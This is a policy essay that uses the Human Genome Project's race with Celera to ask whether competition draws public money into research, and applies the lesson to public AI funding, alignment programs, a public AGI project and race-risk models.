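The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, offers the best test of whether a company's challenge brings in public money. Two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, expected to spend about $3 billion and finish in 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would do the job in three years for $300 million.

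Competition from a company can threaten public research funding as well as increase it. Lambright (2002), in *Managing “Big Science”*, reports that the public genome project had spent $1 billion but sequenced only 4% of the genome, because most of its early work had gone into mapping. Its leaders feared that Congress would see no reason to keep funding work that a company offered to do faster and more cheaply.

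The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, was the quickest to help. Within three days of Venter's challenge, it said it would double its support for the project's British laboratory, to $330 million. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, concentrated the work in five large centers and began buying the same fast sequencing machines that Celera used.

Funding from NIH rose too. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Funding History* gives these figures, which leave out research in the institute's own laboratories:

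| Fiscal year | NIH funding for the project | Change from previous year | Amount for research centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $145.2 million | +14% | $53.1 million |
| 1998 | $171.5 million | +18% | $71.5 million |
| 1999 | $226.7 million | +32% | $138.8 million |
| 2000 | $271.0 million | +20% | $166.7 million |
| 2001 | $308.3 million | +14% | $195.3 million |

The largest percentage rise in the table came in fiscal 1999, which began in October 1998, five months after Celera's announcement. Congress was also increasing NIH's overall budget, so not all of that rise was a response to Celera. NIH's budget grew by 14% to 16% a year between 1998 and 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brief History of NIH Funding* (2013).

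If the project had grown by 15% a year like the rest of NIH, it would have received about $197 million in 1999 and $227 million in 2000. It received $74 million more than that over the two years. If we assume 18% growth, the project's rate in the year before Celera's challenge, the extra is about $55 million. The rivalry may therefore account for between 11% and 15% of what NIH spent on the project in those years.

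Lambright's account supports an estimate of this size. NIH director Harold Varmus helped Collins find tens of millions of dollars within the agency's existing budget, which was easier because the budget was growing. With a flat budget, the same money would have had to come from other medical research.

Much of the response also consisted of reallocating money. Funding for research centers, the large laboratories that could compete with Celera, rose by $67 million in 1999, more than the increase for the whole project. This came at the expense of some smaller work, as grants for individual research projects fell by $18 million.

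The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* makes the response look even smaller, showing NIH funding rising by only 3% in 1999. This is apparently because its figures include the genome institute's own laboratories up to 1998 but not afterward. With those laboratories counted in both years, the rise is 28%. The Department of Energy's own contribution grew by 5% that year and then fell slightly.

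Worldwide figures suggest a much larger boom, but they are weaker evidence about Celera's effect. Stanford University's survey of government and nonprofit funders found that spending on genomics rose from $721 million in 1998 to $1.8 billion in 2000. That total covers all genomics and includes agencies that had little to do with the human genome race. Wellcome's spending in the same survey roughly doubled, from $61 million to $121 million, which is more consistent with its announcement.

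### What the public got for its money

Celera's challenge had a clearer effect on the public project's timetable than on its budget. The project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. Within months, it moved the draft deadline up to the spring of 2000. President Clinton announced both sides' drafts at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished its full sequence in 2003.

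Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA* reports that Mark Guyer, an official at the genome institute, admitted the early draft "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement". It is less clear that rivalry brought the final sequence forward by two years. When the project moved up its draft date for the second time, its leaders credited better sequencing, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*.

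Better machines would probably have saved the public project time even without Celera. Their manufacturer expected them to ensure that the project met its 2005 deadline. Years before Celera existed, two of the project's leading scientists had urged Collins to begin full-scale sequencing. People still disagree about whether the company sped up the public project, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

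The project's openness came from its own rules. Its scientists agreed in Bermuda in February 1996, more than two years before Celera's announcement, to release new sequences within 24 hours. Celera wanted to sell access to its data. When the two sides discussed combining their results in 1999, Celera asked for exclusive commercial rights to distribute the joint data for up to five years, while Collins thought six to twelve months was enough.

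Celera held some genes as intellectual property for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and made them free to use. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%. The public project therefore did good without slowing Celera, by giving everyone a version of the same knowledge that nobody could restrict.

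### Why Sputnik worked better

A foreign government can frighten politicians more than a domestic company can. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the United States had created NASA and passed a law to fund science education. The budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, roughly tripled to about $134 million in 1959.

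Congress could have treated Celera as a cheaper substitute for the public genome project, an option it did not have with the Soviet program. The Department of Energy nearly did so. In 1999 it negotiated with Venter to have Celera do part of the department's share of the sequencing at no cost to the government, but the negotiations ended when the project's other leaders objected.

AI has both kinds of rival. American companies compete with one another, which gives politicians a reason to leave the research to them, while China plays a role somewhat like the Soviet Union's. Republic of Science's *AI for Science* describes how the United States, Britain and China are all turning national AI policy toward scientific research. Fear of China may therefore bring more public money to research than rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic would.

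But fear of falling behind a rival country also affects what a government buys. After Sputnik, the United States paid for teachers and university research, but it also built satellites and rockets. A government that wants to beat China in AI may prefer a faster model to a safer one, and may fund whichever company seems most likely to build it.

### How much public money has AI attracted?

Alarm about AI had not produced a general rise in US research spending by 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* contrasts a new $293 million program for AI in science, part of the government's Genesis initiative, with the president's 2027 budget request. The request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a reduction more than sixteen times the size of the new program.

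Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, welcomed the $293 million but worried about the cut, because the NSF had for decades funded research behind today's AI. The request is only a proposal, and the administration has other reasons to want a smaller NSF. It still counts against the idea that a visible race reliably brings in public money, because politicians can celebrate AI and cut basic research funding in the same year.

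Other programs differ greatly in size and purpose. The last column of the table compares each sum with Anthropic's spending on future models in the first half of 2026.

| Program | Sum | Main purpose | Time Anthropic needs to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US, as proposed in 2023) | $2.6 billion over six years | Computing and data for researchers | 7 weeks |
| Genesis science program (US, 2026) | $293 million | AI for scientific problems | 5 or 6 days |
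| Alignment Project (UK, early 2026) | About £27 million | Research on keeping AI under control | 16 hours |
| AI gigafactories (EU, as announced in 2025) | €20 billion | Computing centers for training very large models | More than a year |

The European plan is the only one in the table on the scale of a frontier company, and the one that most resembles what frontier companies already do. Its centers are supposed to let European companies and scientists train very large models. If they succeed, Europe may become independent of American suppliers, but new competitors could also join the race.

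Britain's program fits the idea of public-interest research much better, since it pays for alignment work that companies might neglect. But some of its money is private. The government set up the fund with help from charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Company contributions add to a small budget, but researchers who hope for more company money may be reluctant to criticize the donors.

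Switzerland has used public resources to build its own model. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, along with its training data and methods, so that others could inspect and reuse them all. Its largest version was far less capable than the frontier models of the time, but it let researchers study how training shapes a model, which they can't do when a company keeps its training data secret.

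### Does the money end up with the companies?

Even a research program for universities can send much of its budget to large companies, because those companies own the chips. The genome project had the same problem. Celera's parent company also owned the manufacturer of the new sequencing machines. Tony White, the parent company's president, later said that "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business," and the public project was one of its customers.

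The National AI Research Resource would give American researchers computing power, data and AI tools that they could not otherwise afford. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, discussed a trial version in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024). Technology companies had offered some researchers free access to their models, but often decided which kinds of research qualified. Myers West argued that the largest companies would also benefit from taxpayers' money if the full program went ahead.

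The AI Now Institute has criticized US industrial policy on AI more broadly for a "glaring lack of any coherent substantive vision for the public good". If a government justifies its spending mainly by the need to win a race, it has no obvious reason to fund a university rather than a company. It may even see subsidizing the leading company as the quickest way to win.

Research that relies on a company's computing can still serve the public, however. A laboratory that rents chips from Amazon can publish a malaria treatment that anyone may use. The payments are also too small to affect competition among AI companies much. If the whole $2.6 billion went to Anthropic in equal parts over six years, it would add about $430 million a year, or 0.6% of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

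The stronger part of AI Now's objection is about who chooses the research questions. A company that lends its model only for research on approved topics can keep researchers from studying its own failures. A government could avoid this by giving researchers money instead of company credits, letting them choose their suppliers, and requiring any supplier to permit independent safety tests.

### The case for a public option

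Some people want governments to build models themselves. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed a federal program to develop models that anyone could reuse. Elected officials would oversee it and could direct it toward public concerns such as privacy. Small businesses and nonprofits could build on its models without depending on a few large companies.

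Schneier and Sanders dismissed the $2.6 billion research resource as mostly a benefit to big technology companies. They also rejected the simpler idea of buying or licensing a company's model for public use, because the government would still neither know in detail how the company had trained it nor control that training. They conceded that a public program might be slower and produce lower-quality results, but thought wider access was worth those drawbacks.

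They considered the project affordable because training a leading model then cost more than $100 million in computing. Companies now spend much more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $100 million about every two days on developing future models. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies already had more than a thousand times as much computing power as universities, and that no university in the world could build a frontier system.

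A government with a budget in the trillions could still afford to compete, but speed may be a harder problem than money. A legislature usually sets budgets a year at a time and has to justify them to voters, while a frontier company can change its plans in weeks. A public model that took three years from proposal to release would be several generations behind the companies' latest models.

Lagging behind companies matters less for research that doesn't need the newest model. Public laboratories can adapt open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. They can also pay to use companies' models. Because of the fall in prices that the OECD found, a fixed budget bought almost five times as much in April 2026 as in January 2024.

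Tech Policy Press' *America Needs Better AI Ambitions* cites weather forecasting accurate enough to save lives as an example of public-interest research. A public agency could fund that without training a rival to GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety research is harder to separate from frontier models, which may fail in ways that older ones do not. Researchers outside the companies would need access to those models, and the companies could refuse unless a law or grant agreement required it.

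### Slower, safer or more useful

Public money can slow frontier progress, make it safer, or give the public more benefit while the companies go as fast as before. A program that achieves one of these goals may do nothing for the others, or may hinder them.

| Use of public money | Frontier speed | Danger from frontier AI | Benefit to the public if companies keep racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying existing models to medicine or weather | Little change | Little change | Direct |
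| Alignment research that anyone can use | May rise | Probably falls | Mostly through lower risk |
| Computing centers for training frontier models | Probably rises | Depends on who uses them and how | Depends on who gets access |
| A public AGI project built for safety | Could rise or fall | Falls if the project stays cautious | Large if others can share the results |

The genome project is an example of the first kind of spending. It gave researchers free data without slowing anyone down, and the data was worth having whether or not it made Celera more careful. Useful AI research can also be worth funding even if it doesn't slow the companies down. A new treatment helps patients whether Anthropic releases its next model in January or July, though they would still be exposed to any risk the race created.

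Alignment research could lower that risk, but companies may give up some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model, this speedup cancels only about a quarter of the benefit of more productive safety research, so the research would still be worth funding.

A grant meant to improve safety can also speed up AI development. Better methods for making a model follow instructions may make it easier to control, but they also make it a better product. A funder that wanted to improve safety without speeding up development much would favor work such as detecting deception, containing models during tests, and checking whether companies had kept their promises.

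### Could a careful public project calm the race?

Of the uses in the table, only the public AGI project is likely to change how the companies behave. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could provide a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to act more cautiously. They claim that cautious public entry improves welfare only in some environments.

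A public project that shared its benefits widely might make companies more careful, because they would fear losing to it less than losing to another company. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team cuts safety further when it dislikes the idea of a rival winning. Facing a public project instead, a company could accept a lower chance of winning in return for a lower risk of disaster.

A public project's entry also adds a competitor, and in the same economists' model, more competitors mean less safety. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects work against each other. Suppose three companies have equal chances of building AGI first, and the winner has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A public project then joins with the same chance of winning as each company, but a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

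| How the companies and the project behave | Risk if a company wins | Risk if the project wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public project | 40% | – | 40% |
| Project is careful, companies do not react | 40% | 10% | 32.5% |
| Project is careful, companies become more careful | 35% | 10% | 28.8% |
| Project is careful, companies hurry | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Project races, companies hurry | 50% | 40% | 47.5% |

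Even if the companies hurried a little, the careful project would still lower the overall risk. The benefit would disappear only if each company's own risk reached 50%. But the example assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which favors the project. In Gan's model, every racing company adds danger before anyone wins, and adding a fourth company makes a catastrophe more likely.

The effect therefore depends on where the project gets its chips and researchers. If it hired researchers away from the companies, or bought chips the companies would otherwise have used, some of the industry's resources would move from speed to safety. If it used new data centers and newly trained staff, the total effort going into AGI would rise. A chip shortage would make the first outcome more likely, and a public program to build more chip factories would make the second more likely.

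According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research, Switzerland is advancing a similar model. Switzerland's Apertus is open, as such a project would be, but it can't show whether a public competitor calms the race. No frontier company has reason to think Apertus might reach AGI first, so none has reason to change speed because of it.

### When it would become one more racer

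The Human Genome Project started as a loose group of academic laboratories. After Celera's challenge, it ran its main centers like factories, with one working 19 hours a day, and stopped the mapping that was supposed to come before sequencing. Others came to judge the project against Celera. Lambright thinks its political support might have eroded if the project had not met its new interim goal.

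A public AI project could also end up rushing its releases if its budget depended on keeping up with companies. Legislators would ask why they were spending billions on a model worse than the ones companies already sold. Its managers could respond by releasing something sooner, and testing would be the easiest step to shorten. Fear of China would add to the pressure, particularly if the government had founded the project to stay ahead.

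Hurrying was reasonable in the genome race, because the worst likely result was a draft with gaps, which scientists filled over the next three years. A government that hurried to build AGI might not be able to correct its mistakes. It could reduce the temptation to hurry by funding the project for many years at once, judging it on safety results, and letting outside evaluators stop its training runs. It could also forbid the project from training a model more capable than the best existing one, but the project could then never reach AGI first, so it might have less influence on the companies.

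A public AI project would also need to limit what it shares. Collins disliked giving Celera new data every 24 hours while Celera kept its own private, even though the purpose of the public project was to provide free data. A public AI project that released its capability findings on the same terms would be doing research for every company in the race and for developers abroad. The project could instead publish its safety methods and medical results, and withhold findings that would mainly help others build stronger models.
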